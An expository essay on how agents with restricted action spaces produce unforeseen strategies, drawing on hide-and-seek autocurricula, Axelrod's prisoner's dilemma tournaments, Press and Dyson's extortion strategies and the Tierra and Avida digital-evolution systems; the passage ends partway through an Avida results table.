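# Open-Ended Behaviour from Agents with Restricted Action Spaces

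## What a small action set limits and what it leaves open

An agent with a restricted action space can take only the actions on a short list its designers fixed in advance. Researchers in game theory, artificial life and machine learning have all found that when several such agents adapt to one another, they sometimes do elaborate things that nobody specified. The questions to ask about any such system are what the agents could do, what they ended up doing, who had foreseen it, and whether new behaviour kept appearing.

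Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated hide-and-seek players that could only move, grab a nearby object and lock an object in place. The hiders earned a point while all of them were out of sight and lost one while a seeker could see any of them. Players earned nothing for touching a box. After about 25 million games, the hiders were dragging boxes together, locking them and sitting inside, though no action or scoring rule was specific to building a shelter.

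### The vocabulary

An *action* is one choice at one step, and the *action space* is the set of actions available to an agent at each step. The space is *restricted* if it is small, the designers have fixed it, and the agent cannot add to it. The *state* is the full condition of the world at one moment, and an *observation* is whatever part of the state the agent receives. A chess player observes the whole board, but a player in Baker and colleagues' simulation sees boxes and other players only when they are inside a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the view.

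A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent has observed so far to its next action. *Strategy* is used more loosely here to mean a recognisable pattern of actions over time that serves a goal, such as building a shelter or punishing a cheat. Game theorists usually say "strategy" for both. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, for example, defines a strategy as a rule that specifies whether to cooperate given the history of the game, which is a policy in the sense above. The distinction is useful because many policies can carry out the same strategy. For example, a hider can build a shelter by fetching either the left box or the right box first. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, similarly distinguish a player's high-level choice from the "implementation policy" that carries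 it out through a sequence of elementary movements.

*Self-play* means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, so that its opponent is always about as good as it is. The backgammon program TD-Gammon was an early success of the method.

Leibo and colleagues also introduced the word *autocurriculum*. In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that a researcher arranges so that an agent can learn something too hard to learn directly. In an autocurriculum, the agents instead set the tasks for one another by adapting. Suppose player one learns a good reply to what player two is doing. Player two's behaviour then scores lower than before, so player two, following its own score, shifts to something else. That changes what counts as a good reply, and player one has to learn again. Neither player needs a drive to experiment, because each keeps changing the problem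 the other faces.

Their illustration is a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and after that there is nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places a white stone after each black one turns the game into Go, which has occupied players for millennia. Both games use the same action, placing a stone on the grid. The one-player game is trivial even though it offers 361 places for the first stone, so the number of available actions alone does not determine a game's depth.

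### Few actions, many policies

An agent with two possible actions can do only two things if it acts once and has no information to act on. An agent that can react to events needs a policy that names an action for every history it can distinguish. With $A$ actions and $H$ distinguishable histories, there are $A^H$ deterministic policies (policies that always take the same action after the same history), because any of the $A$ actions can be assigned to each history. Even with two actions, this number grows exponentially with $H$, which depends on how much the agent can observe and remember.

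In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation between self-interested players, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) in every round. A player who remembers one round can be in four situations, written CC, CD, DC and DD, with its own last move first. One policy responds to these with C, D, C and D, copying the other player's last move. Another always plays D. Choosing one move for each situation gives $2^4 = 16$ possible policies.

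Even when players can only play C or D, remembering more rounds gives them many more possible policies. With two rounds to remember, there are 16 histories and $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ policies. With three, there are 64 histories and $2^{64}$ policies, or about $1.84 \times 10^{19}$ (Murase and Baek, 2020, *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*). Each extra round multiplies the number of histories by four and so raises the number of policies to the fourth power. One machine checking a billion policies a second would need more than five hundred years to check all the three-round policies. *The world of strategies with memory* (2019) lists such policies systematically. Every set with a longer memory contains the equivalents of all the shorter-memory policies, because a player can ignore what it remembers.

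In tic-tac-toe, a player never has more than nine places to move, yet Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) count about $10^{567}$ different deterministic policies for it in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. Their count is conservative because they treat two policies as different only if some opponent could lead both to a position where the policies make different moves. It also excludes policies that involve chance. If an agent can choose between two actions with any probability, even a single history allows infinitely many policies.

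A short list of actions limits agents to results that some sequence of those actions can produce in their particular world. A hide-and-seek player cannot break a box, and a player with only C and D cannot explain itself to its partner except through its moves. Anything elaborate also has to come from many small steps in the right order, and Leibo and colleagues point out that the more complex a useful behaviour is, the less likely an agent is to stumble on it. How much agents can still do depends heavily on their surroundings. With the same actions, Baker and colleagues got between two and six successive stages of strategy, depending on how much they varied the teams, walls and boxes.

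### Why the count proves little

Tic-tac-toe has $10^{567}$ policies, yet most children figure it out in an afternoon, which suggests that a large number of policies doesn't make a game inexhaustible.

Part of the explanation is that many policies are the same in practice. In *Network Structures between Strategies in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma Games*, Kim, Roh and Son (2014) listed every policy with a one-round memory. They counted 32 rather than 16 because they also let each policy choose its opening move. Four of the 32 always play D. A player that opens with D, and plays D whenever its own last move was D, never reaches the two histories in which it has just played C. Its policy's entries for those histories are never used. Each entry can be either C or D, which gives four policies that no opponent could tell apart. This assumes that players never make the wrong move by mistake. If they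 sometimes do, the unused entries come into use. Four more policies always play C, and another two alternate between C and D. Removing the duplicates left 25 policies.

Most of the policies that do differ are bad. Murase and Baek tested theirs for two qualities. A policy is *efficient* if two players who both use it keep cooperating despite very rare mistakes. It is *defensible* if no opponent can outscore it in the long run. These qualities conflict because the player has to forgive accidental defections and punish deliberate ones without knowing which is which.

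| Rounds remembered | Histories | Policies | Both efficient and defensible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 | 8 | 1 in 8,192 |
| 3 | 64 | about $1.84 \times 10^{19}$ | about $7.0 \times 10^{12}$ | about 1 in 2.6 million |

A third round of memory greatly increases the number of good policies but also makes them much harder to find by chance. It also makes a new kind of strategy possible with the same two actions, which the totals in the last row do not show. Suppose one player defects by mistake. Players with a three-round memory can restore cooperation in two steps. The injured player defects once as punishment while the other cooperates, and then both go back to cooperating. With only two rounds of memory, a cheat can repeatedly exploit a player who follows this rule.

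Murase and Baek, however, found this policy by exhaustive search on a supercomputer, and when they later simulated an evolving population, they added it themselves. Their result shows that such policies exist, but not whether players who start out ignorant would ever find one.

Czarnecki and colleagues give the most extreme example of behaviour that is varied but uninteresting. They prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ policies in which each one beats its predecessor and the first beats the last. A learner could follow this cycle practically forever, beating its previous policy at every step. In the proof, the players split the board down the middle, and each fills its own half in an order that encodes an identification number. They then consult a fixed table to see which number is supposed to win, and the designated loser loses on purpose. A Go player would therefore learn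 nothing from watching these policies, even though they all differ.

The important questions, then, are which policies agents find and whether they keep finding new kinds. Kim and colleagues' simulation is a small example of a system that does not produce new kinds. They gave 25 policies equal shares of a population and let those with above-average scores grow at the expense of the rest. The population settled with five policies holding nearly all of it, the largest with 65.5 per cent. No new policies could appear, because a simulation of this type only changes the proportions of those present at the start.

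### Three grades of novelty

People who report surprising behaviour from artificial agents often mean quite different things by "surprising". Three grades are worth separating.

A behaviour is *unprogrammed* if nobody wrote it into the agent or rewarded it directly. The shelters that agents build in hide-and-seek are an example. This is the weakest grade, because the designers may have expected the behaviour and even put boxes in the room hoping to see it.

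A behaviour is *unforeseen* if the designers did not predict it before the run. In one variant of their game, Baker and colleagues had the hiders guard food from the seekers, and expected the hiders to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used their head start, while the seekers could not move, to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers called this "completely surprising to us".

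A behaviour is *new to the record* if it was absent from what people had already done, written or proved about the domain. Leibo and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught Go program that rediscovered several *joseki*, standard sequences of play that human experts already knew. Later in training, it dropped some of them in favour of new variations. Both the joseki and the variations were unprogrammed, but only the variations were new to the record.

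Conversely, a strategy may surprise the system's designers but be familiar to a biologist or a card player, in which case it meets the middle grade but not the strongest. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. The weakest grade requires checking the code and the reward, the middle one the designers' prior expectations, and the strongest the domain's history.

### Complex and open-ended

None of these grades measures whether the novelty lasts. A strategy is *complex* if it takes many coordinated steps, perhaps by several agents, which one can judge from a single recording. Whether a system is *open-ended* depends on what it does over time. As used here, the term means that the system keeps producing behaviour that an observer finds new and can learn from, with no final stage in sight. A system that has stopped producing new kinds of strategy has reached a *plateau*, however intricate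 its last strategy is. Baker and colleagues describe such a limit in hide-and-seek, calling its space of strategies "inherently bounded".

Endless change does not prove open-endedness either. Leibo and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as a cautionary example. When most of a population plays rock, players do better by switching to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and the cycle may repeat forever without producing a new challenge. Self-play can fall into the same loop if an agent forgets how to beat its earlier versions, which is why successful systems usually train against many varied past opponents as well as the latest one.

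The working definition of open-endedness is based on *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), which requires a system's output to be both novel and learnable to an observer. Both are needed because static on a screen never repeats itself but teaches nothing, and a lesson that never changes soon stops being new. Relying on an observer is awkward because two observers with different knowledge may disagree about the same system, but a claim of open-endedness becomes measurable once the observer is specified.

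Researchers use "open-ended" in different ways. In early work in artificial life, the field that tries to reproduce evolution in software, it meant novelty and complexity that keep increasing. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, it often describes the training problem. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) applies it to agents that have no predefined final objective and must cope with any situation in their domain. An agent could do that well without ever showing anyone a new strategy. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) says that "there remains no rigorous definition of open-endedness" and proposes a quantitative measure. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) still lists building credibly open-ended artificial systems as an open problem.

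## Two moves: the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each scores 3 points. If both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0.

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Taking turns to exploit each other is also worse than cooperating, because 5 and 0 average only 2.5. Playing a known number of rounds doesn't help. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so defecting in the round before it can't lose them any later cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every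 earlier round. This reasoning fails only when the players don't know which round will be the last, because defecting now may then lose them the other's cooperation later. Two companies that both keep their prices high are in a similar position, and undercutting the other is the equivalent of defecting.

### Axelrod's tournaments

By 1980 psychologists had published hundreds of articles on this game, but few explained how to play it well. The political scientist Robert Axelrod therefore invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play it against one another. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes two such tournaments.

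The first tournament had fourteen entries, from economists, psychologists, sociologists, political scientists and mathematicians, plus a program that moved at random. Each program played 200 moves against every other program and against a copy of itself. The winner was *tit for tat*, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's last move. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted it, and it was the shortest program entered. Axelrod wrote that its win came "to my considerable surprise". It averaged 504 points a game, where unbroken mutual cooperation would give 600 and unbroken mutual defection 200.

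Tit for tat can't outscore any single opponent, because it defects only after the opponent has done so. It won because it got so many opponents to cooperate. The top eight programs all avoided defecting first, at least until the last couple of moves, and averaged between 472 and 504. The best of the others averaged 401. One of these, JOSS, played tit for tat but defected 10 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated. When it met tit for tat, a defection on the sixth move set off a long exchange of retaliations. A second one, on move 25, led both programs to defect for the rest of the game. JOSS won by 241 points to 236, but both scores were very low.

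For the second tournament, Axelrod sent everyone his analysis of the first. He received 62 entries from six countries. Each game now had a small chance of ending after every move, so nobody could plan for the last move. Only Rapoport submitted tit for tat, and it won again.

Between the two tournaments, the entrants created something like an autocurriculum in which people did the adapting. Axelrod had shown that a more forgiving program, *tit for two tats*, would have won the first tournament. It defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it came 24th. Other entrants had concluded that they could exploit forgiving players. One of their programs, TESTER, defected on its first move to test the opponent's response. If the opponent retaliated, TESTER cooperated and then played tit for tat. If not, it soon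 began defecting every other move, which never triggers retaliation from tit for two tats. TESTER finished 46th because enough of its other opponents retaliated.

Axelrod didn't foresee tit for tat's victory, but the strategy wasn't new. He called it probably the best-known rule for playing the game, and most of the entrants had read that it did well in a preliminary tournament. The programs didn't invent anything themselves, since people had written every rule they followed.

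Its reputation as the best way to play has since suffered. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across all the conditions. *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post about a re-run of Axelrod's second tournament, describes a much larger contest in which the best of his original entries came only 16th. Reinforcement learning had produced almost all of the fifteen strategies above it. The two-move game evidently allowed better strategies than Axelrod's experts had thought of, and machines could find some of them.

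### Strategies that nobody wrote

In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) was among the first to replace the human entrants with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates breeding. Each strategy was a string of 70 letters, each C or D. Sixty-four of them gave the player's move after every possible history of three rounds, and the other six supplied an imaginary history to start from.

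Axelrod began with twenty random strings. Each played against eight programs from the second tournament, which he picked because a strategy's results against them predicted its results against the whole field. High scorers had more offspring. Each offspring combined pieces of two parents' strings, with an occasional random change. He ran this for 50 generations and repeated the experiment 40 times.

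In most runs, the evolved strategies were close to tit for tat, making the same choice 95 per cent of the time. But in eleven runs, the typical strategy did substantially better. It defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, then used the opponent's response to decide what to do next. It kept defecting against the one program that could be exploited this way. With most of the others, it stopped defecting and settled into cooperation.

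Nobody had programmed this behaviour, and Axelrod hadn't foreseen it. He wrote that it achieved more "than had been thought possible". It may have been only partly new, since TESTER had already opened with a defection and followed it with an apology. But no entrant had told opponents apart in this way without losing more to the unexploitable ones than it gained.

The eight opponents never changed, though, which made them easier to exploit. Axelrod pointed out that in a population where losing strategies die out, exploiters would eliminate the players they depended on. In another ten runs, he had the twenty evolving strategies play one another instead. Cooperation typically fell at first, because the random early players didn't respond to what others did, and the best reply to an unresponsive player is to defect. After ten or twenty generations, some players evolved reciprocity, a strategy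 people already knew about, and began to return cooperation when they met it. These players did well with one another and spread, and scores recovered.

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, used evolutionary algorithms to train strategies that could take over a population or resist being taken over. The players had no way to send messages, but some of the resistant strategies evolved a handshake, a pattern of moves by which players could recognise their own kind and treat outsiders differently.

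### Lindgren's growing memories

All of Axelrod's evolving players remembered exactly three rounds. In 1991 the physicist Kristian Lindgren published *Evolutionary Phenomena in Simple Dynamics*, which describes a simulation where the players' memory length could also evolve.

Lindgren wrote each strategy as a string of digits, with 0 for defect and 1 for cooperate. The shortest strings had two digits, the first for what to do after the opponent defects and the second for what to do after it cooperates. Tit for tat is therefore 01, and always defecting is 00. The population started with the four possible two-digit strings and then repeated three steps:

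1. Every strategy plays a long game against every other. Now and then a player makes the opposite move from the one it intended.
2. Strategies that score above the average take up a larger share of the next generation, and the rest shrink.
3. A few of the offspring mutate. One digit may flip, the string may lose half its length, or it may double by adding a copy of itself.

The doubling lets memory grow. When 01 becomes 0101, the player can take one more past move into account, in this case its own. The two halves are identical, so the player behaves as before, but later mutations can make them differ. For example, flipping the first two bits turns 0101 into 1001, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects if they made different ones.

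This matters when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until another accident interrupts them. Two players using 1001 both defect for one round and then go back to cooperating. Their weakness is that one round of punishment is too mild to deter cheating. A player who cheats and is then punished scores 5 + 1 = 6 over two rounds, the same as it would have earned by cooperating.

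Lindgren's population went through long stable periods in which a few strategies persisted. Each period ended suddenly when a mutant spread. Strategies with longer memories gradually took over, and the population eventually settled on ones that took account of four past moves, two by each player. After a mistake, both players defect for two rounds and then resume cooperation. A player who cheats therefore gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over three rounds, less than the 9 from cooperating.

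*Generic Behavior in the Lindgren Non-Spatial Model of Iterated Two Player Games* (Shannon, 1998) tested whether this pattern depended on Lindgren's settings. The long calms and sudden upheavals appeared across a wide range of settings but disappeared when Shannon switched off adaptation, so random drift alone doesn't explain them. *Evolutionary Dynamics in Game-Theoretic Models* (Lindgren, 1996) varied the payoffs, the kinds of mistake and the way strategies were encoded, and also spread the players out in space. One version again evolved a very robust strategy for recovering from errors.

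Of all the experiments with this game, Lindgren's comes closest to being open-ended. Its players came to remember more without being told to, and each successful strategy changed the problem for the next. But the population reached a plateau. *A simple model of cognitive processing in repeated games*, a later paper that also models strategies growing step by step, suggests a reason. When players make mistakes, the successful strategies are those whose mutants rarely do well. Gullible players then have difficulty entering the population, so a new kind of exploiter has fewer players to exploit.

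Some populations never settle into a stable mix of strategies. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, found that strategies with a memory of one round can rise and fall in endless cycles, or even chaotically. The level of cooperation changes unpredictably as the same simple strategies keep replacing one another.

### A strategy for extortion

Some three decades after Axelrod's first tournament, the computational biologist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson proved that simple strategies can force an opponent to accept an unfair split of the points (*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, 2012). A player needs to remember only one round to use them. Researchers had generally assumed that no such strategies existed.

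They called them *zero-determinant strategies*, after a quantity in the proof (a determinant, which is a number calculated from a square grid of numbers) that the player can force to zero. The extortionate ones guarantee that, over a long game,

$$(\text{own average score} - 1) = \chi \times (\text{opponent's average score} - 1).$$

The 1 is what each player would get per round if both always defected, and the equation describes how the two split the surplus above that. The extortioner chooses the factor $\chi$ in advance. With $\chi = 3$, its surplus is three times its opponent's.

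To do this, the player needs four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the last round. The table shows how to derive them for $\chi = 3$.

| Last round | Own points − 1 | Opponent's points − 1 | Own − 3 × opponent's | Divided by 26 | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4/26 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Player was exploited | −1 | 4 | −13 | −13/26 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
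| Player exploited the opponent | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Each entry in the last column is the player's own previous move (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection) plus the number in the preceding column. Dividing by 26 scales the adjustments so that every result is a valid probability, though any divisor of 13 or more would work.

The fifth column is thus the expected change in the player's behaviour from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a player can't keep becoming more or less cooperative forever. If the fifth column averages zero, so does the fourth, which is the fifth multiplied by 26. And if the fourth averages zero, the player's surplus is three times the opponent's. This argument is shorter than Press and Dyson's but gives the same equation. The equation holds however the opponent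 plays, because the argument makes no assumption about the opponent's strategy.

Suppose the opponent always cooperates. Only the first and third rows then come up. If $c$ is the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates, then

$$c = \tfrac{11}{13}\,c + \tfrac{7}{26}\,(1-c), \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \tfrac{7}{11}.$$

The extortioner earns 3 points in 7/11 of the rounds and 5 in the other 4/11, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The opponent earns 3 points in the same 7/11 and nothing in the rest, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11, a ratio of three to one.

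If the opponent never cooperates, both players get 1 point a round. It scores highest by cooperating every time, even though that raises the extortioner's score more. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that repeatedly made small changes to its own policy and kept those that raised its score. With the factor set to 5, it ended up cooperating fully in every trial and earned about 1.59 points a round to the extortioner's 3.94. They had no proof that this always happens. A shrewder opponent that suspects the extortioner might relent could hold out, lowering both players' scores. Press and Dyson remarked that holding out is futile if the extortioner has "gone to lunch" and left its strategy running.

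Other zero-determinant strategies fix the opponent's average score at any chosen value between 1 and 3, whatever the opponent does, but no player can fix its own score this way. Tit for tat is also a zero-determinant strategy, with $\chi = 1$, which splits the surplus equally. Game theorists had studied it for decades without noticing that the same family includes unfair strategies.

Press and Dyson also proved that a longer memory wouldn't help the victim. Against an opponent who remembers only one round, any long-memory strategy produces the same scores as some strategy that also remembers only one round. This is consistent with Lindgren's result, because the proof concerns a single opponent, while his players met many different opponents and a longer memory can help a player tell them apart.

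### Why extortion fails in a crowd

Press and Dyson's title refers to strategies that dominate "any evolutionary opponent", a phrase that is easy to misread. Their evolutionary opponent is one player adjusting to an extortioner that never changes. In an evolving population, extortioners also have to compete for a place in the next generation and play one another. In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Mike Shulman (2012) wrote that he considered the paper "amazing, surprising, insightful, groundbreaking" but was tired of the hype around it, and he called much of the reaction a misinterpretation.

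If two extortioners each insist on three times the other's surplus, only a surplus of zero satisfies both, so they end up defecting constantly for 1 point a round. Two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes get 3. An extortioner can outscore every opponent it meets and still have a lower average than players who never outscore anyone. This problem gets worse as extortion becomes more common.

*Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014) tested whether zero-determinant strategies could survive in simulated populations with regular mutation. The researchers started from three different zero-determinant ancestors and repeated the experiment 200 times. On average, non-zero-determinant strategies replaced all three ancestors. Like the ancestors, the winning strategies remembered only one round. They were groups of similar strategies that kept mutating into one another, which made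 the group hard to displace.

Extortion can still spread by chance early on, in a population of defectors, as *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out. Against a player who always defects, an extortioner scores 1 point a round, the same as the defector, so selection doesn't remove it.

Generous strategies do better in the long run. They use the same mathematics but measure both players' scores from 3 points, the reward for mutual cooperation, instead of from 1. When cooperation breaks down, a generous player accepts a larger share of the loss than its opponent. Two generous players can both get 3 points. In simulated evolution, generous strategies can resist invaders and replace extortioners.

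The evidence from people is mixed. In the first laboratory test, extortionate strategies outscored their human opponents, but people cooperated with them only half as often as with generous ones, and generosity earned more overall. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports that extortion earned more, and suggests that people in the earlier experiment may not have had enough time to learn. If so, people who play for long enough may behave more like Press and Dyson's adapting opponent, cooperating with extortion because doing so raises their own score.

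### Language models as players

Language models differ from the earlier agents because they were trained on large amounts of text, which very likely included descriptions of this game. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) put models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic into evolutionary tournaments alongside classic strategies. Four tournaments varied whether the models were basic or advanced and whether the chance of a game ending after each round was 10 or 25 per cent. A fifth raised that chance to 75 per cent, so games rarely lasted beyond a round or two. A sixth put a random player back into the population in every phase to keep it from stabilising. In the last, three models from rival companies faced an algorithm that updated its estimates of its opponents' behaviour. The models made almost 32,000 decisions in total and wrote a reason for each.

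*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) used Axelrod's payoffs and played each pairing 20 times, because both the models and some of the classic strategies behave partly at random. The models won more often and widened their lead in points as games grew longer.

Neither design is well suited to showing that a model has invented a strategy. A model can win and score well against classic opponents by choosing sensibly among known strategies, or by switching between them as it learns whom it is playing. The prompt in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* even told the model that it was playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game with decades of published advice it could draw on. To credit a model with something new, researchers would have to work out its policy from its moves and compare that policy with the known ones. The model's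 written reasons might help them decide where to look, but those reasons may not match the rule it follows.

### Who found the surprise

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* reports that its learning agents discovered a strategy with a two-round memory, named "memory-two bilateral reciprocity". The strategy beat a wide range of others and spread cooperation when the researchers added it to a mixed population. If no one had described it before, then agents with only two actions produced a new strategy. It is still a form of reciprocity, however, which Axelrod's entrants would have recognised.

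Extortion was a much bigger surprise, and Press and Dyson found it through algebra. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, had already evolved players whose genes were probabilities of cooperating after particular moves, the same kind of rule that an extortioner uses. Their populations moved towards either cooperation or defection, depending on conditions such as the mutation rate. Even if an extortioner had appeared, it would probably not have lasted, since extortioners do so badly against each other. An observer would also have had little reason to notice that one player's surplus was always a fixed multiple of the other's. Press and Dyson worked out what one player could force on another, which evolving players had no need to do. According to Edge's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary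 Opponent"* (2012), Dyson said, "I don't really understand game theory, I just did the math."

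## Small instruction sets: programs that compete for computer memory

Programs that share a computer's memory can interfere with each other more directly than players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, who can influence each other only by cooperating or defecting. One program may be able to run another's code or overwrite it.

A program is a list of instructions in memory. The processor carries out one instruction at each step, and a marker called the *instruction pointer* then moves to the next one unless the instruction makes it jump elsewhere. The designers of the system fix which instructions are available, and this instruction set is the program's action space. The program is the policy, because its code and the contents of memory determine what it does next. Code and data sit in the same memory, so a program that writes to memory can change its own policy or another program's.

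An instruction set can be much larger than it looks. The ecologist Thomas Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, gave the example of *Core War*, a game in which people write programs that try to crash each other. Some versions of its language, Redcode, have only ten operations, but most operations come with one or two operands, which specify what the operation acts on. Counting each combination of operation and operands as a separate instruction gives about $10^{11}$ instructions.

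Ray kept the instruction set for his own system, Tierra, to 32 instructions, counting operands, by letting them act only on a few numbers inside the processor. A program that needs another number has to build it. To make 5, which is 101 in binary, it can start from 0, flip the last digit to get 1, shift twice to the left to get 100, and flip the last digit again. Even with this short list, there are $32^{80}$ possible programs of 80 instructions, or about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$, and Ray didn't know how many of them could copy themselves.

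### Tierra

Ray had first come across self-copying programs in Core War, according to *TIERRA*, an overview on Stanford University's website. His addition was mutation.

Tierra simulates a computer whose shared memory, which Ray called the soup, is usually large enough for 60,000 instructions. Each program in the soup, or *creature*, has its own processor, and the processors take turns. Only the creature can write to the block of memory it occupies, but other creatures can read that block and run its code. When the soup is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing creatures. It generally removes the oldest first, but removes creatures sooner if their instructions have caused errors. Mutations come from bits that flip at random, most often during copying, and some instructions occasionally give a slightly wrong result. Creatures that copy themselves more often before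 they die become more common, without the system scoring them.

Ray wrote the first creature, the *ancestor*, by hand in 80 instructions. It finds its own beginning and end, subtracts to get its length, reserves that much memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and releases the copy as a new creature. Then it starts copying again. It finds places in memory by looking for patterns. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing except stand for 0 and 1. A jump followed by the pattern 0001, for example, moves the pointer to the nearest 1110, the same pattern with every 0 and 1 swapped.

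These patterns made parasites possible. In the ancestor, 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. If a one-bit mutation turns 1100 into 1110, the mutant finds the end marker where the copying routine begins, so it calculates its length as 45 instead of 80 and its offspring lacks a copying routine.

On its own, the offspring can't reproduce. But its search for 1100 continues into the surrounding memory, and if an ordinary creature is close enough, the offspring runs that creature's copying routine to copy itself. This doesn't harm the host directly, but the host has to compete with a shorter program that takes less time to copy. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. When Ray switched mutation off and put hosts and parasites together, their numbers rose and fell in cycles. When parasites became too common,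 they ran out of nearby hosts and died, and the hosts then recovered.

Several further strategies evolved in response:

- **Resistance.** Some creatures of 79 instructions resisted the original parasite. When Ray placed one parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out. Resistant creatures dominated some populations for long periods.
- **Getting past resistance.** A parasite of 51 instructions could live off the resistant creatures. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length, and none of them could.
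- **Hyper-parasites.** These creatures exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, control never returned to the parasite's own code. Instead, the routine loaded the hyper-parasite's position and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction.
- **Cooperation.** The survivors were closely related, and some came to depend on each other. Creatures of 61 instructions could reproduce only beside a similar neighbour, because they jumped to a pattern at the neighbour's end to get back to their own beginning. They were 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor.
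- **Cheating.** Creatures of only 27 instructions sat between two cooperating neighbours and captured the pointer as it passed.

Nobody had programmed these strategies, and Ray hadn't foreseen them. "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," he told *Messenger*, a University of Delaware publication, in 1992. Biologists already knew about parasites, immunity and cheats, but the code that carried out these strategies was new. The shortest creature had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor Ray had designed, which he conceded was "not a particularly clever one".

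Ray did make such strategies more likely, however. Parasites could exist only because he let creatures run each other's code, and he designed the language so that a mutated program would often still work.

Parasites also helped keep the population varied. Ray started a soup with hosts of 20 sizes and no mutation, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest were left. When he repeated this with one type of parasite added, 16 sizes, including the parasite's, survived a run of similar length.

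Ray's longest Tierra runs, of up to 2.86 billion instructions, suggest that its evolution was not open-ended, although he described it that way. In these runs, creatures had no built-in advantage from being large or small. Creatures around 80 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then gave way within one or two million to creatures 400 to 800 instructions long. More periods of stability and sudden change followed, but Ray never saw a population settle at smaller or much larger sizes. Two populations died out soon after their dominant creatures grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, probably because such long programs could no longer copy themselves accurately. Another run, which favoured large creatures, produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions, though a longer program doesn't necessarily have a new strategy.

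Tierra eventually stops producing new kinds of creature, as other systems of this type have. Statistical comparisons between such systems and natural evolution also suggest that the systems stop producing new kinds.

### Avida: rewarding the steps

Avida, a later system in the same tradition, gives each program private memory, so parasites like Tierra's can't run a neighbour's code. Programs compete for places on a grid, and those that perform calculations chosen by the designer get more processing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to test how much a complex ability depends on such rewards.

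The instruction set had 26 instructions. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but couldn't do any logic. Programs could read strings of 32 binary digits, and they ran faster if they output the correct answer to any of nine logic functions. Only one instruction, *nand*, performed logic. It compares two digits and returns 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. The hardest of the nine functions, EQU, returns 1 wherever two strings have the same digit. Computing EQU takes at least five *nand* operations, coordinated with other instructions that move the digits in and out. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

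Performing one of the simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers then varied which functions earned a reward.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven of the eight simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

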